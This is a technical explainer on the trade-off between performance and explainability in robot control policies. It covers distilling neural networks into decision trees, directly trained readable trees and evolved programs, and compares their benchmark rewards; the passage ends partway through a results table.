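# Performance and explainability in robot AI: how the trade-off works and how to weigh it for an application

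## Robot controllers, readable models and opaque models

The performance–explainability trade-off is the idea that the AI systems that do a job best tend to be the ones people understand least. In robotics, it applies to the controller, the part of a robot that decides what to do next. An engineer can write or train a small controller that a colleague can check line by line, or train a large neural network, a model with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. The network may handle far more situations, but nobody can check it line by line. How much a designer gives up with either choice depends on the robot's task and on what "performance" and "explainability" mean for a machine that moves around and touches things.

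### From sensing to movement

Researchers call a robot's controller its policy, the rule or model that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The word comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard set-up. At each step the policy receives the current state (the readings that describe the situation) and returns an action. The action changes the state, and the learner receives a reward, a number that the designer has defined. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are the successive rewards and γ, a discount factor below 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

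Few robots run on a single rule of this kind. In the traditional design, perception software uses camera images and other readings to estimate what is where, a planner picks a sequence of steps, and motor control turns each step into forces at the wheels or joints, making corrections many times a second. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) gives the example of a user who asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Perception has to find the bottle and motor control has to grip it, but it is the plan that surprises the user. The robot will fetch a warm drink, pour it into a cup and add ice, because the refrigerator has no drink left.

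Each layer can have its own policy, so a readable planner can direct opaque motor control. A single network can also do the work of every layer, as in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

### What counts as performance

Much of the literature describes a trade-off between *accuracy*, the share of a model's answers that are right, and interpretability. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, prefer the word "performance" because accuracy is only one of several measures. For robots, there are stronger reasons to prefer it. Often no single right answer exists, since a gripper can approach a cup from many sides. Each action also changes what the robot will sense next, so one slightly wrong move can lead to a situation not covered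 in training. Kohler and colleagues saw this when they trained simple policies to copy expert networks. Copies that learned only from situations the expert had visited earned less reward than copies that also learned the expert's answers for situations they reached themselves.

Robot engineers look at the success rate (the share of attempts that complete the task), speed, and total reward where a simulator supplies one. They also need a separate count of harmful failures, such as collisions and dropped loads, because an average doesn't show them. Suppose one arm completes 98 attempts in 100 and strikes a worker in one of the other two, while a second arm completes 93 and simply stops in the other seven. Few factories would want the first arm, even though its success rate is higher.

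Reward is also an imperfect measure, because a person has to specify it and may leave out something that matters. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that people ask for interpretable models when the quantity a model optimises differs from what matters in use. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was correct in the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. A person who reads the model might notice this kind of error, which a good test score does not reveal.

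### Reading a policy by hand

MountainCar is a standard practice problem in reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley, its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, and it has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed. The state is two numbers, position and velocity, with negative velocity meaning leftward motion. Kohler and colleagues print a policy for it that computes one score for each possible action and takes the action with the highest score:

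```
push left  =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
no push    = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
push right = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
```

Put the car at position −0.5, close to the bottom of the valley. The position term and the constant together give 0.0905 for a left push, −0.5275 for no push and 0.4355 for a right push. Velocity decides the rest:

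| Score | Moving left (velocity −0.03) | Moving right (velocity +0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Push left | **1.015** | −0.834 |
| No push | −1.205 | 0.150 |
| Push right | 0.188 | **0.683** |

In both cases the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, so the car gains energy with every swing.

The three lines also show that "push the way the car is moving" is a fair summary of the policy near the valley floor but wrong near the turning points. At position −0.5, the left and right scores are equal at a velocity of about −0.009, so a car that is standing still or moving left more slowly than that gets a push to the right. Above a velocity of about 0.067, the middle score is highest and the car coasts. Higher up the left slope, at position −1.0, the switch from left to right comes at about −0.031, so the policy starts pushing right while the car is still climbing left.

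The car's policy needed six multiplications and six additions per decision. A conventional network uses each of its weights in at least one multiplication every time it computes an action, so a person doing one multiplication per second without stopping would need almost 32 years per billion weights to check a single movement. Even then, the check would only show that the arithmetic was right, not explain the action. Every coefficient in the car's policy belongs to a named quantity, whereas a large network starts from pixel values and computes intermediate quantities that have no names. Crook and colleagues point out that these quantities also combine in non-linear ways, so the effect of one depends on the others.

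The hand calculation tests what Lipton calls *simulatability*, which is whether a person can work out a model's output from its inputs and parameters in reasonable time. He notes that the term has two senses, because reading a whole model can take more work than tracing one decision. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, might have a thousand end points even though each decision passes through only ten questions.

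Kohler and colleagues devised a measurement for each sense. They first rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step Python, because a policy stored in a file and called with one command looks short whatever it contains. They then recorded how long each program took to choose an action and how many bytes it filled. Trees were more readable than neural networks by running time, but small networks were sometimes more readable by size than trees with a similar number of parameters. Both measurements are only proxies for human effort, though the running-time result agrees with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand. Lipton had already argued that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact network, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. Knowing that a policy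 is a tree or a program is therefore not enough to tell whether a person can read it.

### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

An *interpretable policy* is one whose structure a person can read and follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes interpretable models as constrained in form, for instance to a few rules or terms, and notes that what counts as interpretable varies by field. An *opaque model*, or black box, is one that a person cannot follow by reading it. The usual remedy is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. *Explainability* means that people can learn why a system acted as it did, either by reading the model or from a post-hoc explanation.

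*TREX* (2026) uses the same division and also separates explanations of a policy's overall behaviour from explanations of a single decision. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) adds a group between the two routes, made up of training methods with a built-in component that produces explanations. These methods produce them while the robot is still learning, so a person can step in if the robot earns its reward in an unacceptable way.

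The two routes differ in which model controls the robot. Kohler and colleagues obtained their simple policies by *distillation*, which means training a simple policy to imitate a complex one. If the simple policy then controls the robot, the robot has an interpretable policy. If the complex policy still controls the robot and the simple one is used only to describe it, the simple one is a post-hoc explanation, and it can be wrong.

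*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and treats a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. If a user asks the robot why it is going to the pantry, "Your brother drank the last cold one this morning" is a plausible answer. It is faithful only if the empty refrigerator shelf caused the trip. If the network instead sends the robot to the pantry whenever the kitchen light is off, the answer is unfaithful, and the user will predict the robot's next trip wrongly.

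Rudin argues that an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even full agreement on outputs would not be enough, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. An interpretable policy avoids this problem because a person can read the same text that the robot executes.

### Task breadth and degree of autonomy

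Two properties of the application affect how much the trade-off matters. *Task breadth* is the range of tasks, objects and settings that one robot must handle. *Degree of autonomy* is how much the robot decides and does without a person approving or supervising. The two vary separately. A warehouse arm that stacks identical boxes in an empty building has a narrow task and high autonomy. A home robot that can fold laundry and load a dishwasher, but waits for a remote operator to approve each step, has broad tasks and little autonomy. Greater breadth means a policy must cover more situations, which tends to make it longer. Greater autonomy makes it less likely that a person will be there to catch a bad decision before it takes effect.

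### The DARPA chart

The idea of a trade-off is older than modern robot learning. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, trace it to statistics, where the comparison was first between a model's flexibility and its interpretability. The best-known chart of the trade-off comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US military, which started a programme on explainable AI in 2017. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, plotted families of learning methods by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees were at the opposite end. The programme aimed to make the methods more explainable without making them less accurate.

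The chart was not based on measurements. In his slides, Gunning labels explainability "(notional)" and leaves a future evaluator to measure how well existing methods perform and explain. Gunning and Aha also call the chart notional in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, and Turek, a later manager of the programme, kept the label in his presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Rudin, who rejects the idea of a general trade-off, complains that the chart was not drawn from data and that its axes have no units.

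The chart also fits robots poorly. Half of the programme's test problems concerned autonomous systems such as simulated drones, for which prediction accuracy is the wrong measure. For those problems, Gunning asked only for explanations of high-level decisions that would be meaningful to an operator, and excluded low-level motor control. The chart cannot show a system that is readable at one level and opaque at another.

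Herm and colleagues did collect data, though on medical diagnosis. They trained five types of model on two tasks and had about 200 medical students rate how explainable each model's output was. On a small table of heart patients, a deep network reached 84% accuracy and a decision tree 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On brain scans, the network reached 89% and the tree 58%. The accuracy ranking roughly matched the charts, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the data.

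The students' explainability ranking did not match the usual charts. Such charts usually put linear models at the most explainable end, but the students ranked decision trees and random forests, which are collections of trees, higher. Each forest here contained 100 trees, too many to trace by hand, so the students were probably rating the tree-shaped picture they saw rather than the model behind it. The readable models were also weak. The linear model scored 44% on the brain scans, where answering "no tumour" every time would have scored 55%. The comparison is therefore little guide to how well a carefully built readable model could do.

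Crook and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the one shown in the chart. They say that for *some* real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa. An engineer can test this for a robot by choosing one task, measuring the performance and explainability of every available controller, and discarding any controller that another beats on both. The remaining controllers form the *trade-off curve*. The curve can be steep or nearly flat, and for some tasks it may shrink to a single controller that is both the most explainable and the best-performing.

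## How controllers that people can read are built and trained

The three-line MountainCar policy is simple enough for a person to have written. On harder tasks, the thresholds and coefficients usually have to come from training, and the standard training method suits neural networks far better than decision trees. It computes a gradient, which measures how the reward would change if each weight moved a little, and then moves every weight in the direction that increases the reward. Moving a tree's threshold a little usually changes nothing, until some state falls on the other side of it and the robot takes a completely different action. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move the threshold.

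Engineers work around this problem by first training a neural network and then training a decision tree to imitate it, by making the tree's branching smooth during training, or by testing many short programs and keeping the ones that score well.

### Copying an expert network

Distillation starts from an expert, usually a network that already does the task well. In the basic version, an engineer runs the expert, records each state and the action the expert takes, and fits a decision tree to these records. CART, a common fitting algorithm, builds the tree from the top down, choosing at each branch the question that best separates the recorded actions.

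A tree copied this way has the weakness described earlier: one wrong action can lead to a state the expert never visited, where the tree is likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The total cost J then satisfies

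J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

and on some tasks the loss really is that large. Take 100 steps and one disagreement in 1,000. The copy has about a 10% chance of slipping somewhere along the way, and a slip can spoil up to 100 steps, so the average loss can be as high as 10 steps. If mistakes did not breed further mistakes, it would be 0.1.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing examples:

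1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a tree.
2. Let the tree control the robot, and record the states it gets into, including the ones that follow its own mistakes.
3. Look up what the expert would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier ones, refit the tree on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that did best in validation.

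The extra loss is now at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate on the collected states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T. If a single mistake ruins the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

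A copy made with DAgger can perform far better than a plain copy. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues distilled a network for Lunar Lander into decision trees. In this simulated task, a spacecraft has to set down between two flags, and a reward above 200 counts as success. A plain copy with 256 leaves (the end points of the tree) scored −285.5, while a copy made with DAgger scored 184.7 with only 32 leaves.

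DAgger counts every disagreement the same, although many of them hardly matter. On cart-pole, where the controller has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, either push will do while the pole is nearly vertical, but the wrong push ends the run once the pole is about to fall. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built this into an algorithm called VIPER. It uses Q(s, a), the total reward to come if the robot takes action a in state s and the expert controls it from then on. Many expert networks compute this number anyway. Each recorded state gets a weight equal to the gap between its best and its worst action:

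weight(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

VIPER draws training examples in proportion to these weights and fits the tree to them with CART. Suppose the two pushes are worth 100 and 99 in one state, and 100 and 5 in another. The wrong push loses 1 in the first state and 95 in the second, so VIPER draws the second state 95 times as often. As a result, most of the tree's questions deal with states where a wrong push loses a lot.

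On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. The tree's inputs were quantities such as the ball's position and speed, which the researchers had extracted from the screen images, whereas its expert worked from pixels. The other policies in this section also depend on named inputs of this kind.

A tree of 769 nodes is too big for a person to take in. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them exhaustively. For a simplified Pong, they distilled a 31-node tree that never lost in testing, but a checking program found that it could lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can swing back and forth and miss. They traced the fault to a region where the tree chose a poor action and added one question at the top of the tree by hand. The checker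 then proved that the corrected policy never loses the simplified game. The original network did not fail from that starting point, but they could not tell whether it failed from others.

Decision trees get large quickly when a robot has many joints. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the VIPER tree had 9,757 nodes and a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started from a much better HalfCheetah network, with a reward of 8,898. They distilled it into a tree of at most 1,024 leaves, which had a reward of 5,023. Their tree was smaller and their network was stronger, so it is unclear from these two results which difference caused the larger drop in reward.

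Ringer and Tokic also tried to shrink trees after distillation. Their best method counts how often the robot uses each node, removes rarely used nodes in batches, runs the policy again and undoes any removal that lowers the reward too much. This check is needed because a rarely used node may still prevent a failure. On a version of Lunar Lander, the reward fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 137.9 with 116, then rose to 206.4 with 32. Scores varied widely between episodes, so some of this is noise, but stopping at 116 leaves would have left a larger tree with a lower reward than continuing to 32.

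Even a well-weighted copy can miss the best tree of its size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not yet make the best trade between size and performance. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, show how this happens in a world of four cells. The cells form a two-by-two square, the robot can move up, down, left or right, and it earns reward for every action it takes in the bottom-right cell. One question is enough for a perfect policy:

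```
if x ≤ 1 (left column):  go right
otherwise:               go down
```

Even a perfect expert can be impossible to copy with a one-question tree. All actions are equally good in the goal cell, so the expert may choose "left" there. It then uses three different actions, but a one-question tree has only two leaves. VIPER almost always found the perfect tree when the expert chose at random between equally good actions, and did worse when the expert always took the first on its list. Distillation rewards a tree for resembling the expert, but the tree that resembles it most may not be the best policy.

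### Training the tree itself

The Interpretable Continuous Control Tree (ICCT), developed by Paleja and colleagues, learns directly from reward, without an expert. "Continuous" means that the policy outputs amounts, such as how much throttle to apply, instead of picking from a list of actions.

An older idea, the soft decision tree, is the starting point. Node i of a soft tree computes

yᵢ = σ(α(wᵢ · x − bᵢ)),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

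Here x is the list of inputs, wᵢ holds one weight per input, bᵢ is a threshold and α sets how steep the curve is. The result, between 0 and 1, is the share of the decision that goes down the left branch. The tree's output blends all its leaves and changes smoothly, so the tree can be trained with gradients. But a person can hardly read it, because every node mixes all the inputs and every leaf contributes to every action.

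Earlier researchers trained a soft tree and hardened it afterwards, which could wreck the policy. In Paleja and colleagues' tests on Lunar Lander, a soft tree scored 226.4 and its hardened version −451.6. An ICCT hardens the tree at every step of training instead:

1. In each node, find the input k with the largest weight (ignoring its sign) and drop all the others, which leaves wᵢₖxₖ − bᵢ.
2. Replace the share by a yes or no: take the left branch if α(wᵢₖxₖ − bᵢ) > 0, and the right branch otherwise.
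3. At the leaf, compute each action from a short linear formula, the sum of βⱼxⱼ + φⱼ over only e of the inputs. The designer sets e in advance, and training learns which inputs to keep.

Picking the largest weight and answering yes or no are both jumps, which would normally leave the gradient at zero. The method gets past this with a device called the straight-through trick. It computes a hard choice (1 for the winner, 0 for the rest) and a soft choice (shares that add up to 1), and combines them:

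h = h_hard + h_soft − stop_gradient(h_soft)

The two soft terms cancel in value, so h equals the hard choice and the robot acts on it. But the last term passes on no gradient, so training adjusts the weights as if the choice had been soft. The gradient is only approximate, but the engineer reads the same tree that earned the reward in training. Training still uses a neural network as a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to, but the critic isn't needed once the robot is in use.

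One path in a tree that Paleja and colleagues print for Lunar Lander says that if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the craft's angular velocity is above zero, then

```
main engine  = 2.1 × angle + 0.2
side engines = 9.8 × angle − 0.5
```

At a tilt of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the outputs are 0.41 and 0.48. The side-engine output changes sign at about 0.05 radians, so an engineer can tell by reading the controller at what tilt the sideways thrust reverses.

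The next table gives average rewards over five training runs for three of the six tasks. In Multi-Lane Ring and Figure-8, the policy drives one car among simulated human drivers and has to keep all the traffic flowing smoothly.

| Controller | Lunar Lander | Multi-Lane Ring | Figure-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled tree, plain | −285.5 | 503.2 | 831.1 |
| Distilled tree, DAgger | 184.7 | 1,249.4 | **1,113.8** |
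| ICCT, one input per formula | 190.1 | 1,269.6 | 1,072.4 |
| ICCT, two inputs | 258.4 | 1,280.4 | 1,088.6 |
| ICCT, three inputs | 275.8 | **1,280.8** | 1,048.7 |
| ICCT, all inputs | **300.5** | 1,248.6 | 994.1 |
| Medium network | 288.7 | 1,239.5 | 1,077.7 |
| Largest network | 298.5 | 1,011.9 | 1,104.3 |

In Lunar Lander, readable policies of the same type show a trade-off between simplicity and performance. All four ICCTs have eight leaves, and the reward rises from 190 to 300 as their formulas get longer. When each formula uses one input, a person can work out a decision with three comparisons and two multiplications. Using all eight inputs raises the number of multiplications to sixteen, which is tedious but possible. Going from one input to two matters most because it raises the reward above 200, the mark for success.

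The longest version of the tree has 165 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and matches a network with 68,610. This comparison overstates what the tree achieves, because Lunar Lander does not need a large model. The medium network reached 288.7 with 222 parameters.

The best tree beats every network on Multi-Lane Ring. Paleja and colleagues report a 33% advantage, which is relative to the average of their three networks, including a very small one that scored 646. The tree's advantage over the medium network is about 3%. The largest network probably did badly because its training was unstable. The standard error of its score was 141, compared with 8 for the tree.

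On Figure-8, by contrast, the tree distilled with DAgger scored higher than the directly trained trees. It had 16 leaves with a fixed action at each, and it scored slightly above its own expert, though the margin was within the noise. Adding inputs beyond two made the directly trained trees worse. Direct training therefore has no general advantage over distillation, even in experiments by researchers who set out to show one. They also demonstrated an ICCT on a physical test bed with 14 small robot cars on a figure-8 track, but reported no scores for it.

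### Fixed actions and linear specialists

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) use the same straight-through trick in a method called SYMPOL, but put a fixed action at each leaf, so a reader only has to follow the questions to the end, with no arithmetic. The trees could have up to 255 nodes, but averaged about 50 after the researchers removed redundant branches. Trees that were distilled from networks and limited to a depth of eight averaged 292 nodes. In his thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) gives another reason to expect smaller trees from gradient training, which adjusts all the questions together, whereas CART chooses them one at a time.

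This can make training unstable, because changing the top question sends states down different paths through the whole tree. Marton and colleagues stabilize it by collecting progressively more experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount.

SYMPOL matched the network on cart-pole and nearly did so on a version of MountainCar, where its main rule was again to push the way the car is already moving. On Lunar Lander it scored −57 against the network's 241, which was the best result among the readable trees compared but far from a safe landing. Physical tasks often depend on a combination of quantities, such as how far the craft leans together with how fast it is turning. A tree that tests one quantity at a time can only approximate a rule based on such a combination, through a series of single-quantity tests. Marton and colleagues therefore expect their trees to do best where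 the inputs are categories. In one grid world with lava to avoid, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network 0.760.

Fixed leaves do not fully explain the Lunar Lander result, since an ICCT with 32 fixed leaves scored 192. The two groups used different learning algorithms and probably different versions of the task, so their scores are not directly comparable.

Marton and colleagues also show what reading a policy can achieve. They trained SYMPOL in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The resulting tree solved the task every time, but it contained no check for the goal. It had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. The researchers predicted that it would fail if the layout changed, and when they moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. Opaque policies failed in the same way, but only a well-chosen test would have revealed their problem.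 After training on varied layouts, the new tree did check for the goal, and it solved the changed worlds.

Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, in *SMOSE*, drop the tree and keep the formulas. Their policy consists of eight "experts", each a set of linear formulas that turns the state s into motor commands, and a router that chooses among them:

```
scores = Θ · s              (one score per expert)
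m      = the expert with the highest score
action = θₘ · s             (only expert m acts)
```

Training adjusts the router's weights Θ and the experts' weights θ together. A penalty for uneven use keeps the router from relying on the same few experts in every state.

This design can control bodies that are harder to control than those in the tasks so far. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, SMOSE earned a reward of 4,224, or 97% of what a network with 73,484 parameters earned. SMOSE has 1,872 parameters and uses 360 of them for any one decision. On HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, it earned only about 62% of the large network's reward.

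A controller's behaviour can be hard to understand even when its formulas are short. Vincze and colleagues go through all eight experts for Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target, and read several of the formulas as pushing the fingertip away from the target. They suggest that one of these builds momentum for the other experts to use. That may be right, but the formulas alone do not confirm this guess about how the experts work together. The researchers also distil the router into small decision trees to help people read it, but the trees are only a post-hoc explanation, since the robot still acts on the router's own weights.

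### Learning which questions to ask

ICCT and SYMPOL both need a maximum tree size in advance. If it is too small, no good policy fits, and if it is too large, someone has to prune the result. It would be better if training could decide for itself which questions are worth asking. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) proposed a way to do this by turning the questions into actions. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal name for the loop of states, actions and rewards.)

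In the four-cell world, the policy starts each decision with only bounds on the robot's position, with x and y each between 0 and 2. It can either move the robot or test a condition such as "is x ≤ 1?". A test narrows the bounds without moving the robot, and a move resets them. A policy that assigns a test or a move to every possible set of bounds is a decision tree, with the tests as its nodes and the moves as its leaves. A small reward or penalty for each test controls how large the tree gets.

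The policy must not have access to the true coordinates. If it did, it would not need to query them, and training would not produce a tree. Kohler, Akrour and Preux prove that this restriction turns the task into finding a good *memoryless policy* under *partial observation*, a problem already known to be hard. Such a policy receives only part of the state and cannot use earlier observations. Finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

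The trouble arises because the robot could be in any of the four cells while the bounds are still wide open. Going right is correct in the left column but useless in the top-right cell. The value of "go right" is therefore an average over the cells, weighted by how often the robot is in each. Those weights depend on the policy, so when the learner changes one choice, the values of its other choices change too. A policy that picks right or down with equal probability also reaches the goal from any cell, without asking any questions. For some settings of the question reward, it beats the one-question tree, but it cannot be read as a fixed rule.

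With a question reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, Kohler, Akrour and Preux's formulas give the one-question tree a value of about 74 and a policy that always goes right a value of about 50. Yet Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, ended with a tree with no questions in almost all of 100 runs. Across a wide range of training settings, Q-learning found the best tree 3% of the time, but it found the best policy 50% of the time when it was given the coordinates. Variants that use the true position only during training did better but were still unreliable.

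A control experiment supports the diagnosis. The researchers built a similar world in which the next state is random whatever the policy does, as when a program sorts a shuffled pile of examples into classes. The policy cannot influence which states lie behind a given set of bounds there, so the values stop shifting. The same algorithms consistently found the best tree in that world, so trees themselves were not the obstacle.

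The problem also occurs outside toy worlds. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* had reported that its method and distillation did about equally well on cart-pole. When Kohler, Akrour and Preux repeated the experiment with trees of at most two questions per path, the best direct set-up averaged 139 out of 200, while a typical distilled tree scored 185. Some direct runs produced good trees, but the most common result was a tree that always pushed the cart in the same direction.

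This result covers only trees built by treating each question as an action, so it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proof does not apply to ICCT and SYMPOL, where the tree's size is fixed, the whole state is available at every node, and the gradient updates all the questions at once. Kohler, Akrour and Preux recommend that researchers focus on distillation or on trees of fixed shape. Fixed-shape trees can also be difficult to train, as SYMPOL's need for extra stabilisation shows, but for a different reason.

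### Writing or evolving a program

Search by trial and error can change the shape of a policy freely, because it needs no gradient. In *genetic programming*, a computer generates a population of random short programs, runs each one in a simulator, keeps the best, and makes new ones by altering or recombining them. After many generations, the remaining programs can be good controllers. Some methods store a program as a list of instructions, and others as a graph in which one calculation feeds the next. Decision trees can evolve in the same way. The search takes a lot of computation, because every candidate has to control the simulated robot before it gets a score. Vincze and colleagues say that one such method for trees matches neural networks on simple tasks but needs an extremely large amount of computation.

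They also compare SMOSE with evolved programs, using scores read off another group's published plots. The programs scored lower than SMOSE on five of six tasks, often by a wide margin, such as about 1,090 against 4,224 on Walker2d. On Swimmer, a simulated chain of links that must propel itself through fluid, the programs scored about 280, against 45 for SMOSE and 93 for the best network in the comparison. The networks probably scored low because of how they were trained, so this result doesn't show that programs suit swimming better than networks do. Ringer and Tokic report 355 on a slightly older version of Swimmer for a network trained with another algorithm, and the same score for the tree they distilled from it.

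The search can use a large language model to revise programs instead of altering them at random. The model receives the current program, its score and a description of the robot, and returns a rewritten version, which the search tests in the simulator like any other candidate. The model can also write the first draft. Its code often comes with descriptive variable names and comments, which help a reader but can be wrong. A comment such as "slow down near people" is only a plausible explanation, in the sense used earlier, until someone checks that the code below it makes the robot slow down near people.

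If a language model writes the program before deployment, an engineer can check and edit the code, then test the final version. The model may be opaque, but it plays no part in controlling the robot. Systems where the model writes new code while the robot is running lose this advantage unless someone reads each program before it runs.

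## How large the performance gap is, and what it depends on

Readable controllers perform as well as neural networks on cart-pole but much worse on HalfCheetah. Part of this difference comes from the tasks themselves, and the rest comes from how researchers measure performance and explainability and how well they search for a good readable policy.

### What a trade-off curve measures

Give every available policy π a performance score J(π) and an interpretability score I(π). A policy drops off the trade-off curve even if another only ties with it on one score and beats it on the other. If an application needs an interpretability of at least c, the performance gap is

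gap(c) = highest J(π) of any policy − highest J(π) among policies with I(π) ≥ c

The gap on a task therefore depends on how strict the explainability requirement is, and a stricter requirement can widen it but not narrow it. The gap can also grow suddenly. When Ringer and Tokic pruned their trees step by step, the reward on most tasks declined gradually until the tree reached a certain size, then dropped sharply. A designer who requires a tree slightly below that size can lose most of the performance.

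The choice of interpretability score can decide which policies are on the curve at all. Lunar Lander has eight state variables and four possible actions. Compare a balanced tree of 128 leaves with a small network that has two layers of four units:

| | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one decision | 7 comparisons | 64 multiplications |
| Text to read in full | 127 questions | 12 formulas |

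If a decision tree and a neural network earn the same reward, which one stays on the trade-off curve depends on how interpretability is defined. The tree does if interpretability means little work per decision, and the network does if it means little text to read.

Performance scores can also mislead. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) tested controllers in a simulator built on data from a Belgian offshore wind farm. A network cut the farm's imbalance costs (the costs of delivering more or less power than planned) by 93%, and a readable policy cut them by 82%. The gap is only 11 percentage points, but the costs that remained under the readable policy were about two and a half times those under the network.

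How often a policy agrees with an expert is a poor substitute for measuring its reward. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled a weak Lunar Lander network into a decision tree and into a linear policy with scores like those of the MountainCar policy. The tree chose the network's action in 78% of states and the linear policy in 73%. Yet the tree earned less than half of the network's reward, while the linear policy earned almost twice as much as the network.

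Even with good scores, an experiment can only compare the policies that someone has found:

measured gap = (best opaque policy − best readable policy that exists) + (best readable policy that exists − best readable policy found)

Only the part in the first brackets is performance lost by requiring the policy to be readable. The other part arises because training didn't find the best readable policy, and better training can remove it. Experiments usually measure only the sum, because nobody knows how well the best readable policy would perform.

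### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler and colleagues looked for patterns across 16 tasks: eight classic control problems such as cart-pole and Lunar Lander, four simulated robots and four Atari games. They took expert networks from a public collection and distilled them into 15 kinds of small policy. One was linear, five were decision trees of different sizes, and five were oblique trees, which compare a weighted sum of several quantities with a threshold at each branch. The other four were small networks, the largest with two layers of 16 units.

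They produced about 40,000 policies, of which about 35,000 were for classic control, 5,000 for the simulated robots and 400 for Atari. Most of the evidence therefore comes from classic control, which has the easiest tasks.

One study scored each policy by running time and program size, as stand-ins for simulatability, and tested whether every policy had to be rewritten as plain Python first. Without rewriting, policies of the same type got nearly the same score however many parameters they had, although people in user studies find large trees harder to follow than small ones. The scores reflected that difference only when the policies were rewritten.

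For each task, Kohler and colleagues then picked the best policy of each kind and ran it for 100 new episodes, so that a lucky score during selection would not count.

The small policies almost always matched the expert on classic control tasks. On the simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the distillation method that worked best for each group. No single type of policy gave the best balance of performance and interpretability on every task. By either measure of interpretability, a small network was best on Lunar Lander and a tree was best on Pong.

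The expected trade-off reversed in Pong, where only policies above a certain level of interpretability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that a simple form can keep a policy from overfitting its training data. The larger policies may also have needed more training than they got.

Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, has 180 state variables and 18 actions. None of the small policies solved it, including the small networks, so the failure is not specific to trees or formulas. A readable policy may still exist, because the researchers distilled each Atari expert only a few times and with limited data.

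"Solved" is also a lenient standard. Kohler and colleagues set the pass mark for HalfCheetah at 3,000, and some fairly readable policies reached it. That score is about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's network earned on a version of the same task. A policy that reaches the pass mark can make the robot run, but the mark doesn't measure how much faster the robot would run with a network.

The rewards that Ringer and Tokic report show the size of the gap more directly. The next table lists them with the number of state variables in each task. Acrobot is a two-part pendulum that has to swing itself upwards.

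| Task | State variables | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | −102 | −101 |
| Pendulum | 3 | −207 | −174 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 488 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 6 | −86 | −84 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
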